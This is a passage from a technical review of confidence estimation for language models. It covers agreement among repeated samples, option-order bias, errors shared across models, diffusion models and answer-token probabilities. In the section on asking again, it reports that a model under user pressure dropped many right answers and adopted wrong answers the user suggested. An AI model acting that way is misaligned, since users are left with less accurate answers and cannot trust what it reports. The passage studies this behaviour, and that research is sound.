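For gpt-4.1 on AIME, q is 0.17 and the largest possible correlation is about 0.65. The observed correlation of 0.31 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, which matches the value Zhang and colleagues computed directly from the runs. Across the three models, they found AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.68 on GPQA and 0.74 to 0.85 on AIME, so agreement is a weak signal on GPQA and a fairly good one on AIME. They also ranked the runs by the probability that two randomly drawn samples agree. This measure uses the whole distribution of answers, but it did no better than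 the modal share.

### The number of possible answers

With four options and 50 samples, at least 13 samples must give the same answer, so C cannot fall below 0.26 on GPQA if every sample gives a valid letter. Pure guessing produces more agreement than that, because one option will usually come out ahead by chance. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives an approximation for the expected largest share when n guesses fall evenly on m options:

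1/m + √(2 ln m / (nm)).

For GPQA the formula gives 0.37, but it somewhat overestimates when there are few options. A normal approximation gives about 0.32. On AIME, 50 uniformly random guesses from a thousand numbers would usually include one matching pair or none, so the most common answer's share would be 0.04 or 0.02.

The same modal share therefore means different things on the two benchmarks. A model that can rule out two of the four options on GPQA and guesses between the others will have a modal share a little above 0.5, and it will be right half the time at best. On AIME, a failed calculation can end in many different numbers, so half the samples are less likely to agree by accident. This probably explains much of the difference between the correlations, but AIME also differs from GPQA in subject and difficulty, and Ding's design cannot separate these causes. A threshold chosen on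 multiple-choice questions shouldn't be used for questions with open answers.

### Wrong answers at high agreement

On GPQA, gpt-4.1's repeated answers agreed with each other more than any other model's in the audit, but it was no more accurate than mini. The table covers runs in which at least 80% of the samples agreed. The last column gives the share of questions on which every runner's result was confidently wrong. Ding defines a result as confidently wrong here if C is at least 0.8 and sample accuracy is at most 0.3.

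| Model on GPQA (group) | Runs with C ≥ 0.8 | Majority wrong in those runs | ECE | Questions confidently wrong for every runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano (first) | 50% | 50% | 0.36 | 9% |
| mini (first) | 67% | 43% | 0.33 | 15% |
| mini (second) | 59% | 39% | 0.30 | 11% |
| mini, chain of thought (second) | 59% | 28% | 0.22 | 8% |
| mini (third) | 62% | 36% | 0.30 | 14% |
| gpt-4.1 (third) | 77% | 48% | 0.41 | 28% |

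A system that automatically trusted gpt-4.1 at this threshold would accept 77% of its answers, and 48% of those would be wrong. Still, answers above the threshold were more likely to be right than those below it. Judging from the table, gpt-4.1's majority answer was right about 35% of the time below 0.8 and 52% of the time above it. For mini in the same group, the figures are about 32% and 64%.

A stricter threshold would not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues' figures show that all 50 samples agreed in 227 of gpt-4.1's 450 GPQA runs, but the unanimous answer was right in only 59% of them. Unanimous answers from mini were right 74% of the time without chain of thought and 83% with it. Those 227 gpt-4.1 runs also tie at the maximum modal share, so the modal share cannot rank them.

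The calibration errors mostly reflect the difference between average agreement and average accuracy. For gpt-4.1 the difference is 0.89 − 0.48 = 0.41, exactly its ECE, which is what happens when agreement is higher than accuracy in every bin. Chain of thought reduced mini's ECE mainly by making it more accurate, since its average agreement hardly changed. Its effect on how well agreement ranks the answers is less certain: the correlation with M rose by 0.12 on GPQA, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.27. (Correlation and ECE answer different questions, so one can improve without the other.)

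To test whether the missing version records could explain the result, Ding reran 48 GPQA questions on logged versions of gpt-4.1 and mini, with 20 samples per question and one fixed prompt. Both models were right on 48% of the questions, but gpt-4.1's answers again agreed more, with a mean modal share of 0.89 compared with 0.82 for mini. The rerun was too small to confirm that agreement is also worse at ranking answers for gpt-4.1. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.35 for gpt-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, and the interval for the difference easily included zero.

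In the main data, gpt-4.1's correlation was lower than mini's by 0.18 on GPQA (95% interval 0.03 to 0.31) and by 0.26 on AIME. However, Ding chose this comparison after earlier analyses of the same data, so its p-values are descriptive rather than confirmatory.

Ding also calls gpt-4.1 the "frontier" model and concludes that agreement works worst for it. But gpt-4.1 is a non-reasoning model from April 2025, and even at release it scored about the same as mini on these subjects. OpenAI reported 48.1% for gpt-4.1 and 49.6% for mini on the 2024 AIME, and their GPQA scores, given above, are nearly equal. The audit therefore compares two models of similar accuracy, one of which gives the same answer more often. It doesn't show that agreement becomes less informative as models become more capable.

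### The order of the options

Repeated sampling varies the model's random choices but leaves the prompt the same. If something in the prompt, such as the order of multiple-choice options, biases the model toward one answer, it biases every sample the same way, and the resulting agreement looks like confidence.

Ding tested whether reordering the answer options changes a model's most common answer, using 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter. Mini and gpt-4.1 answered each question 50 times in the original order and in two random orders. The text of the most common answer stayed the same across the orders on only 35% of the questions for mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models chose D about 15 to 16% of the time, whichever option was there, compared with the 25% expected if they chose each letter equally often.

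Some of the changes in the shuffle test would probably have occurred without reordering the options. Zhang and colleagues compared two runs by mini on the same question, taken from different groups of runners, and found different majority answers on 40% of GPQA questions.

Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and gpt-4.1's from 46% to 39%. Avoiding D cannot explain this on its own, because each letter was correct equally often in the original order and random shuffling keeps that balance on average. A letter preference should therefore lower accuracy about as much before shuffling as after. The drop might be due to chance, to the models having seen the questions in their original order during training, or to an error in matching the answer key to the new order. Ding calls the drop suggestive, and mini's intervals before and after shuffling overlap.

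Ding attributes the avoidance of D to its position, but the option labelled D was always last, so the letter could also be the cause. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem. Moving the correct answer through all four positions on a test about teaching showed that some models avoid D, but not whether they avoid the letter or the last position.

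*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) used two tests to separate bias toward certain option letters from bias toward certain positions in the list. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label any position, hardly changed the overall bias. Removing the letters and scoring the option texts directly reduced it markedly, which suggests that the letters are a main cause. The remaining bias varied irregularly between models and tasks. Samples drawn with the options in a fixed order cannot reveal either bias, but reordering the options between samples would turn some of the agreement caused by bias into visible disagreement.

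### The same wrong answer in different runs

On GPQA, gpt-4.1's confident errors often recurred across runners, which suggests that they were not just accidents of sampling. The model was confidently wrong for at least one runner on 50% of the questions and for every runner on 28%. On two questions whose listed answer was B, every runner's majority chose C across several of the comparisons. The 28% is limited evidence of recurrence, because questions had only about two or three runners on average, and some had one. Some of the errors may also be due to faults in the benchmark, since Ding found a minority of questions that seem ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

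Zhang and colleagues estimated how much agreement on wrong answers to expect if a model simply had a preferred wrong answer to each question. For each run with a wrong majority, they used the other runs on that question to estimate how often the model was right and how its errors were distributed. They then simulated independent samples from those probabilities, kept the simulated runs with a wrong majority, and compared their average agreement with that of the real run. For the GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59 to 78% on AIME.

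They repeated the analysis on five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 9 to 122 billion parameters. This time they collected the data themselves, using four runs of 32 samples per question, a fixed prompt and a temperature of 0.7. The simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

This is expected when the prompt is fixed, because the samples are then independent draws from the same answer distribution. The shortfall for GPT-4.1 may therefore come from the runners' different prompts, which the simulation averaged together. Zhang and colleagues consider this possibility but cannot rule out a difference between the model families, because the two datasets differ both in model family and in whether the prompt varied.

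Samples can agree on a wrong answer even when they are independent. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.95, about 95% of its samples will agree on that answer, no matter how many are drawn.

On AIME, majorities were much less stable from one run to another. Mini's majority answer differed between the two runs on 82% of the problems, and on 78% of those where at least 84% of the first run's samples agreed. Yet in the fifth of mini's AIME runs with the highest agreement, the majority was right 74% of the time. If the accuracy was similar here, about half of the highly consistent first runs must have reached a correct answer that the second run did not reproduce. A question's difficulty cannot explain that, so the runners' prompts, output limits or methods of reading the answer probably had a large effect. High agreement within a run therefore doesn't show that the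 same model would give the same answer in a slightly different set-up.

### Errors shared between models

Asking a second model might catch a wrong answer that the first model prefers. Ding tried this with three Claude models from Anthropic (claude-haiku-4.5, claude-sonnet-4.6 and claude-opus-4.7), sampling each of 48 GPQA questions ten times. Ding treats the test as exploratory because it was not possible to control the temperature and these models reason internally even when asked for a direct answer.

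Opus's repeated answers agreed the most, with a mean modal share of 0.94. When C was at least 0.8, 36% of its majority answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet. Ding interprets this as the GPT-4.1 pattern recurring in another model family, but the evidence is thin. The majority accuracies of 0.58 for Opus and 0.63 for Sonnet differ by only two questions, and the correlations between agreement and correctness, 0.44 for Opus and 0.74 for Sonnet, have overlapping intervals.

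Comparing wrong answers is more informative. Ding used 46 questions that gpt-4.1 had also answered. Among those that gpt-4.1 and a given Claude model both got wrong, Ding counted how often the two chose the same option, and compared this with the rate expected from how often each model chose each wrong letter.

| Compared with gpt-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Observed rate | Expected rate | p-value |
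|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Sonnet | 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| Opus | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

These shared errors also tended to have high agreement within each model. Across the three pairs, gpt-4.1 and the Claude model gave the same majority answer on 48 to 63% of the questions. Together with the table, this implies that roughly a fifth to just under half of these matching answers were wrong.

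In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same tendency on a much larger scale. Among 71 models on a four-option benchmark, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a second benchmark, most of whose questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A strong second model from a different company may therefore be a less independent check than it seems.

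Some shared errors come from faults in the answer key. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option marked wrong on seven questions, and in six of these the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But such close agreement was rare, and most of the questions that every model got wrong had a sound key, so a few faulty questions cannot account for a 60% rate of shared errors.

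When a second model gives a different answer, that is still a reason to doubt the first. Hamidieh et al., in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When a model's own samples agreed closely, the other models disagreed with it more on wrong answers than on right ones. Adding this disagreement to the uncertainty score improved the choice of which answers to withhold. These results are compatible with models often making the same errors, which makes agreement from a second model less reassuring than agreement from an independent witness.

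### Stated confidence, P(True) and saving samples

Ding also compared agreement with two other signals, stated confidence and P(True), on 50 GPQA questions using gpt-4.1-mini. Ding measured stated confidence by averaging ten ratings the model gave of its confidence, from 0 to 100, and P(True) by using the model's verdict on its own most common answer. As in Müller and colleagues' experiment, the P(True) score is not the probability of the answer token, so the comparison does not test local confidence.

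| Signal | Questions with a usable score | Correlation with M (95% interval) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal share | 50 | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 50 | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 0.39 |
| Average of ranks | 50 | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.55) | 0.13 |

The modal share has the highest correlation, but the intervals are too wide to rank the measures. Much of the improvement in the combined score's ECE could be a coincidence, because ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5 whatever the model does, and mini is right on about half of GPQA. On 50 AIME problems, stated confidence was usable for only three, and P(True) had a correlation of 0.12.

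Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the existing data, Ding stopped drawing samples once a consensus had formed. This reduced the average number of samples per question from 50 to 19.8, and the majority answer was wrong just as often, about 60% of the time. Like Bahuguna's two-stage rule, it saved computation but did not improve accuracy.

Using agreement to choose between models worked less well. Ding simulated a system that passed questions with low agreement to gpt-4.1, a more expensive model. Its accuracy peaked at 36%, slightly above the 34% from passing questions on at random but below the 40% from always using mini. Repeated answers from gpt-4.1 agreed with each other more often than mini's but were no more likely to be right.

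## Answers that are stable and wrong, or varied and right

A model's samples can agree closely on a wrong answer, as gpt-4.1's 48% error rate at high agreement on GPQA showed. A model can also give several different answers that are all right. Both are possible because the modal share only measures how concentrated a model's answers are, and one can calculate it without knowing which answers are right.

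### Stable errors in diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right, but a masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over many steps. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, using the text on both sides, and a decoding rule selects which predictions to keep. The model can therefore settle on an answer before it fills in the reasoning that comes earlier in the text.

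In *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, Amador Diaz Lopez tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of two diffusion language models, Dream (7 billion parameters) and LLaDA (8 billion). Each of the four versions answered 100 questions from each of four sets (ARC-Challenge, MMLU, GSM8K and a collection of true-or-false logic expressions). Each question was run 20 times per version, giving 1,600 model–question pairs and 32,000 runs. Once these models fill in a token, they never change it.

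Concentration within a run measures how early the output settles. It is the fraction of output positions that already hold their final token, averaged over the whole run. A run that fills its positions at a steady pace scores about 0.5, and one that settles almost immediately scores close to 1. A question's score is the mean over its 20 runs. This measure differs from local confidence because it is based on timing rather than probability. Concentration across runs is the share of the 20 final answers that match the most common answer.

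Both measures were positively related to correctness. After adjusting for model and dataset, a rise of 0.1 in within-run concentration multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.19, and a rise of 0.1 in the modal share multiplied them by 1.39. With both measures in the same regression, the figures were 1.16 and 1.27, so each carried some information that the other lacked. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, multiplying the odds by 1.39 raises the chance to 58%. (An odds ratio describes a trend and doesn't show that either measure is calibrated.)

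The modal share has the larger odds ratio, but that doesn't make it more useful here, because it cannot rank the 84% of pairs for which all 20 answers agreed. Within-run concentration varied much more, and going from its lower quartile (0.50) to its upper quartile (0.92) corresponds to roughly double the odds.

In 78 pairs, both measures were at least 0.9 and the most common answer was wrong. These pairs made up 4.9% of the sample and 13.4% of all errors, and in 77 of them all 20 runs gave the same wrong answer. Twelve questions produced this kind of error in at least two of the four models. Still, about 19% of the 418 answers that met both thresholds were wrong, compared with about 43% of the rest. Some of that difference may come from the mix of models and question sets, because within-run concentration varied greatly between them.

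The 78 cases are a small part of the stable errors because few outputs settled early enough to meet the within-run threshold. The percentages imply about 580 errors. Only 169 pairs had a modal share below 0.9, so more than 400 of the errors, or about 70%, must have had a modal share of at least 0.9. At least 28% of the answers with that much agreement were wrong.

Amador Diaz Lopez also showed that timing within one run helps predict whether other runs will disagree. The AUROC was 0.854, compared with 0.753 for predictions from the model and question set alone. This could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate agreement, but it would not reveal wrong answers that every run gives.

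*Test-Time Scaling for Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Aware Remasking* (2026) gives a reason to be wary of early stability on hard problems. The model solved none of a set of hard reasoning questions when the decoding rule first kept tokens that were confident and stable from step to step. It solved 9.33% when the rule first kept the tokens whose predictions changed most often. The experiment compares the order in which tokens are kept, on questions selected for difficulty, so it doesn't measure how often stable tokens are wrong in general.

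### What counts as a stable error

Stable errors are also common in models that write from left to right. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct produced ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. That figure doesn't include errors whose wording varied but whose meaning stayed the same.

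*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning as the greedy answer.

The number of errors that meet such a definition depends on the sampling settings. If the model gives a wrong answer with probability p, all n samples will give that answer with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95, that is 60% with 10 samples and 36% with 20. Temperature can matter even more. Suppose a model has two possible one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.8 at T = 1. Fifteen samples will all be wrong about 4% of the time. At T = 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and that figure becomes about 40%. Like modal shares, rates of stable error are therefore not comparable between studies with different settings.

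### Asking again in a conversation

A user who doubts an answer is more likely to ask again than to draw 20 samples. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested the effect of asking again on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 200 questions from TriviaQA. After the model's first answer, the user asked it to answer again, but to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. Eighty-one answers were wrong both times. The accuracy figures imply that the model got exactly 81 questions wrong at first, so asking again corrected none of its errors.

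Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of the 81 errors, and continuing to the tenth corrected three. Starting a new chat with the original question corrected none. In larger tests, with 230 errors from Qwen2.5-7B, 160 from Llama-3-8B, 139 from Mistral-7B and 61 from Qwen2.5-32B, neither method corrected more than 5% of the errors.

These results don't show that the wrong answers had a high modal share, because asking again in a chat is not independent sampling. Independent samples all come from the same distribution, P(a | x), where x is the question. In a chat, the second answer comes from P(a₂ | x, a₁, r), because the prompt now includes the first answer, a₁, and the new request, r. In this experiment, the request also discouraged the model from changing its answer.

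Tran also used greedy decoding throughout. A fresh chat removes the earlier answer from the prompt, but greedy decoding should normally give the same response to the same question. If a one-token wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 and every alternative has less, greedy decoding will return it in every fresh chat, while 60% of independent samples will give something else. The fresh chat's failure is therefore weak evidence of how the model's answers would have varied under sampling.

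Pressure from the user changed answers mostly for the worse. When the user said the answer seemed wrong without suggesting another, the model abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones. A user who trusts an answer more when it survives a challenge would therefore reject many right answers. When the user stated the right answer, the model corrected 75 to 95% of its 81 errors, depending on the phrasing. But when the user simply stated a plausible wrong answer, the model changed 77 right answers to wrong ones, so it was largely adopting whatever answer the user supplied.

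Local confidence, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, was also misleading in these conversations. After the user asked again, it rose by 0.14 on average, while accuracy fell from 59.5% to 57.0%. Tokens that repeat text already in the prompt become more probable whether or not the text is true. Local confidence had ranked the first answers well, with an AUROC of 0.852, but its AUROC fell to 0.630 after the user argued for a wrong answer.

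Letting the model decline to answer repaired no errors, but it was still useful because it removed most of them. The model declined on 94% of the 81 questions it had got wrong twice and on 62% of the 114 it had got right twice. It still answered about 5 questions in the first group and 43 in the second, leaving about three quarters of all the questions unanswered.

### Questions with several right answers

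Agreement can also be low when nearly every answer is right. A model asked to name an over-the-counter headache drug might answer "ibuprofen" in 12 of 20 samples, "acetaminophen" in six and something wrong in two. It is right 90% of the time, but the most common answer's share is only 0.6, and a score based on matching samples gives "acetaminophen" a confidence of 0.3.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built a set of 12,000 questions to study this problem. The questions cover awards, political offices, regions, rivers, languages and types of number, and each has one, two, four or six right answers. Most follow a template such as "name one person who received this award between these years". Widening the range of years adds right answers without changing the question's form. For each question, the team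 drew 20 samples at a temperature of 1 to measure agreement, and used GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct and which meant the same thing.

The table shows average accuracy and confidence, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The token score is based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

| Number of right answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
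| Agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Token score | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

As the number of right answers to a question rose from one to six, accuracy rose by about 14 points and agreement fell by about 15. Agreement went from slightly above accuracy to 26 points below it. The token score fell too, because a model has several plausible ways to begin its response when a question has several right answers. Two people shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, for example, so a response can start with either name. The entropy of the first token rose from 1.22 with one right answer to 1.68 with six.

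Wang and colleagues conclude that nearly all the methods become badly miscalibrated on questions with several right answers. The averages support this for agreement. But the average token score moved closer to accuracy, from 30 points above it on questions with one right answer to 9 points above it on questions with six. The gap for P(True) also narrowed, from 31 points to 14. A fall in confidence harms a measure that was about right to begin with, but it can partly correct one that was much too high.

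The team also found that agreement fell more in larger models, and suggests that larger models know more of the right answers. In the Llama family, agreement fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points for the 8-billion one. Size isn't the only factor, though, since agreement also fell by only 5.6 points for Qwen2.5-72B and by 7.9 for DeepSeek-V3, which is much larger.

Mixing questions with different numbers of right answers also made the scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For Llama-3.1-70B, the AUROC of agreement was 0.802 on questions with one right answer and 0.753 on a mix of all four types. The AUROC of the token score fell from 0.809 to 0.738. Both scores still ranked answers fairly well, so the paper overstates the drop by calling it a collapse.

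### Adding up the probabilities

To repair the problem, Wang and colleagues propose Semantic Confidence Aggregation, which adds up the probabilities of different answers instead of relying on the most common one. The method has four steps:

1. Draw 20 responses and record the probability p(s) of each full response s.
2. Group the responses by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group.
3. Discard groups whose total is below a threshold.
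4. Add up the totals of the remaining groups.

The threshold made almost no difference. With a threshold of zero, the grouping has no effect either, and the score is the sum of p(s) over all 20 responses. Adding up how often each answer occurs instead would not work without a threshold, because those shares sum to 1 for every question. The team tested this too, and the AUROC was exactly 0.5.

On the full mixture of questions, the new score had an AUROC of 0.767 for Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 0.753 for agreement. On questions with one right answer, the difference was not statistically significant. Results for most of the other open models were similar, but for Qwen2.5-32B, P(True) did better on the mixture, at 0.770 against 0.738. This is likely because P(True) measures confidence in one proposed answer, so other right answers interfere with it less.

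The improvement is small, and the mathematics of the method helps to explain why. A response is drawn with probability p(s) and then adds p(s) to the score, so the expected score over 20 samples is

20 × Σ p(s)²,

where the sum runs over every possible response. The sum of squares is the probability that two independent samples are word-for-word identical. The score is therefore another measure of concentration, and it still falls when a model divides its probability among several right answers.

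For simplicity, suppose each answer has only one wording. The table gives the expected score in four cases, ignoring the small contribution from rare answers.

| Answer probabilities | Modal share | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer at 0.90 | 0.90 | 16.2 |
| Two right answers at 0.45 each | 0.45 | 8.1 |
| One right and one wrong answer at 0.45 each | 0.45 | 8.1 |
| One answer at 0.45, the rest widely scattered | 0.45 | 4.1 |

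The new score ranks two strong answers above one strong answer among many weak ones, which the modal share cannot do. This may explain its advantage. But it gives two right answers the same value as one right and one wrong answer with the same probabilities, as would any score that depends only on answer probabilities.

The sums can also be far above 1, so they are not probabilities of being right. The paper presents the method as a way to calibrate confidence but tests it only with AUROC.

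### Ambiguous questions

Some questions have several right answers because they can be read in several ways. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of asking how many levels a game has. Both 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising, are valid answers. A predictor trained on semantic entropy gave the model's response a 73.8% chance of being wrong. Before treating disagreement between answers as a sign of error, one would need to check whether they contradict each other or respond to different readings of the question.

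High agreement doesn't show that a question is clear, either. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) points out that different readings of a question can lead to the same answer, which hides the ambiguity. It adds that answers can vary under a single reading, making the question seem more ambiguous than it is. A model may also use the same reading for every answer.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that uncertainty scores for Gemma-3-12b could be misleadingly high or low. The model's correct answers had higher scores on questions with several right answers than on questions with only one, and those scores overlapped more with the scores of its wrong answers. Scores were lower on ambiguous questions than on questions the model answered wrongly, because it often chose one reading arbitrarily and answered consistently.

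## Why the answer token is probable even when the answer is wrong

Repeated answers can agree on a mistake when the model is very likely to make it. The answer token is often probable simply because the text before it has already given the answer, which makes the token easy to predict whether or not the answer is right.

### How a trace settles the answer

In one GSM8K question, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the task is to find the total number of bolts. The right answer is 3. A model might read "half that much" as half a bolt and get 2.5. The table gives invented probabilities for the two traces, treating each number as one token.

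| Point in the response | Trace that ends in 3 | Trace that ends in 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of white fibre | "1": 0.80 | "0.5": 0.20 |
| Result of the addition | "3": 0.98 | "2.5": 0.98 |
| Final answer | "3": 0.99 | "2.5": 0.99 |

The model's uncertainty about how much white fibre the robe needs appears only in the first row. After the model writes "0.5", the rest is simple addition, and the last line repeats the sum. The probability of the final token measures how well the answer fits the trace, and 2.5 fits the mistaken trace as well as 3 fits the correct one.

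People who make a mistake halfway through a calculation usually still copy their result into the last line. When a model learns to predict such text, a wrong result in the working is good evidence that the same wrong result will follow, so training does little to discourage the model from giving that result a high probability.

In symbols, suppose trace r states a result c(r). The model then gives

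P(a | x, r) ≈ 1 − ε when a = c(r),

where ε is small. Whether the answer is right depends on c(r), but local confidence depends only on ε. If ε has the same distribution for right and wrong traces, local confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. Sampling the question again draws a new trace. About 80% of new traces would get the amount of white fibre right and about 20% would not, so the modal share picks up the uncertainty that the answer token misses.

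The answer token's probability is still some evidence of correctness if wrong traces state their results less clearly than right ones. A confused trace might state two different totals or stop before reaching one, and either would make ε larger. This may be why right responses passed Bahuguna's 10-nat margin slightly more often than wrong ones.

A high answer-token probability doesn't prove that the model is copying from the trace, because the token would be just as probable if the model had settled on its answer early and written a trace to match. One could test for copying by changing the result in a finished trace and checking whether the predicted answer changes too. Ma and colleagues note that answer tokens can be very likely after incorrect reasoning, but they did not run this test. Their calibration results show how little the final probabilities vary.

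### Answer tokens and whole responses in five models

The team tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,319 questions from GSM8K, 400 from GSMHard (a version with larger numbers) and 300 from SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems. It prompted each model to put its final number after four hash signs, which separated the answer tokens from the trace. In one example, the last step of the trace is "8 − 7 = 1", and the next line repeats the 1.

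The table compares the ECE of the mean probability of the answer tokens with that of the mean over the whole response. Both are arithmetic means.

| Model | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: answer tokens | GSM8K: whole response | GSMHard: accuracy | GSMHard: answer tokens | GSMHard: whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.5% | 0.218 | 0.124 | 25.8% | 0.725 | 0.636 |
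| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 65.0% | 0.304 | 0.253 | 32.0% | 0.637 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8% | 0.062 | 0.035 | 70.1% | 0.298 | 0.266 |

The ECE of the answer tokens is close to the model's error rate in every row. For example, Qwen3-8B got 19.0% of the GSMHard questions wrong, and its ECE was 0.190. The two match this closely when a model gives nearly every answer a probability of about 1. If confidence is above accuracy in every bin, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On that assumption, mean answer-token confidence was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all 15 combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy ranged from 26% to 97%. Llama-3.1-8B's mean confidence fell only from 0.99 on GSM8K to 0.97 on GSMHard, although its accuracy fell by 47 points.

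Averaging over the whole response gave a lower ECE in every row of the table. Ma and colleagues report that this held for all their combinations, but with the geometric mean, Qwen3-8B's ECE on SVAMP was higher for the whole response (0.033) than for the answer tokens (0.028). The whole response had the lower ECE in the other 29 like-for-like comparisons, counting both kinds of mean, though some of the intervals overlap.

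The whole-response score can have a lower ECE without being better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A trace contains many free choices of wording, and their lower probabilities pull the average down for right and wrong responses alike. For an overconfident model, that alone reduces the ECE. The average can also remain far too high. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, it was about 0.81, while accuracy was 35%.

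Following the average token probability through the response gives better evidence. Ma and colleagues plotted the running mean of Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities on GSM8K, separately for responses that ended in right and wrong answers. The curves overlapped at first, when many responses used similar opening phrases. Later, the mean tended to rise in responses with right answers and fall in those with wrong ones.

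Ma and colleagues conclude that the signal need not come from any single token, and that small differences build up along the trace. The robe example suggests why one mistake may be hard to see, since the difference between 0.80 and 0.20 where the traces divide changes the arithmetic mean over 100 tokens by only 0.006. For the curves to separate clearly, wrong responses probably need lower probabilities at many points. But the curves are averages over many responses, so they don't show how reliably one could judge a single response.

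The team also kept the trace and answer fixed and recalculated the models' distribution for each answer token several times with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network. With Llama-3.1-8B, each pass gave a similarly concentrated distribution, but the average over the passes was more spread out. The passes must therefore have favoured different tokens, so a high answer-token probability can depend on small details of the model's internal computation.

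Turning this disagreement into a confidence score reduced Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.152. But this low ECE is partly due to tuning. The team chose the dropout rate on 100 labelled questions for each model and dataset, and on the GSM8K tuning questions, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 increased the same model's ECE from 0.159 to 0.510.

### Tokens that spelling, grammar and format make probable

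A token that isn't copied from a trace can still be probable because the words before it make it easy to predict. If a model answers "Theodore Roosevelt" to a question about a president, "Roosevelt" is likely after "Theodore". When the answer is a full sentence, many of its tokens repeat the question or complete a stock phrase. Their high probabilities show that the sentence is well formed but give little evidence that it names the right person.

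Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested how well average token probability indicates whether an answer is right. Kazei put 784 factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning mode off, greedy decoding and a 64-token limit. Each response's score was the mean log-probability of its tokens. The model got 235 questions right and 402 wrong, and declined to answer the other 147.

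The mean log probability per token was about −0.10 nats for correct answers and −0.15 for incorrect ones, equivalent to geometric mean probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.86 per token. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and Kazei describes the score as weakly informative and not usable as a predictor. The incorrect group appears to include refusals, so the difference between correct answers and attempted but incorrect ones could be somewhat larger or smaller.

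One of the most confident errors was the answer that Theodore Roosevelt was president from 1909 to 1913, when the president was William Howard Taft. The answer's mean log-probability was −0.05, a probability of about 0.95 per token. But the name itself could have had a much lower probability. If the answer was 15 tokens long, its log-probabilities add up to −0.75, which a single token with a probability of 0.47 could account for. That token could have been the first in the name, with every other token having a probability close to 1.

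An answer can also consist of probable tokens and be impossible as a whole. Kazei dropped an early set of 26 sports questions because the model got none of them right. It once answered that the Los Angeles Dodgers had beaten the Chicago Cubs in the 2023 World Series. The two teams play in the same league, so they cannot meet in the World Series. The answer still had a mean log-probability of −0.091, slightly higher than the average for right answers in the main set.

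Refusals scored highly for a similar reason. When asked about the 2025 film *Mickey 17*, the model gave a stock sentence about its knowledge cutoff and said that there was no such film, again with a mean log-probability of −0.05. All the refusals came from the 488 questions that Kazei classed as post-cutoff, meaning that their answers should be too recent for the model's training data. (The classification is imprecise, because 107 of these answers predate the stated cutoff by the dataset's dates.) Accuracy on these questions was 19.5%, compared with 33.3% on the obscure questions classed as pre-cutoff, but the mean log-probabilities were almost the same, at −0.145 and −0.149. The fluent refusals probably helped to keep the post-cutoff average up.

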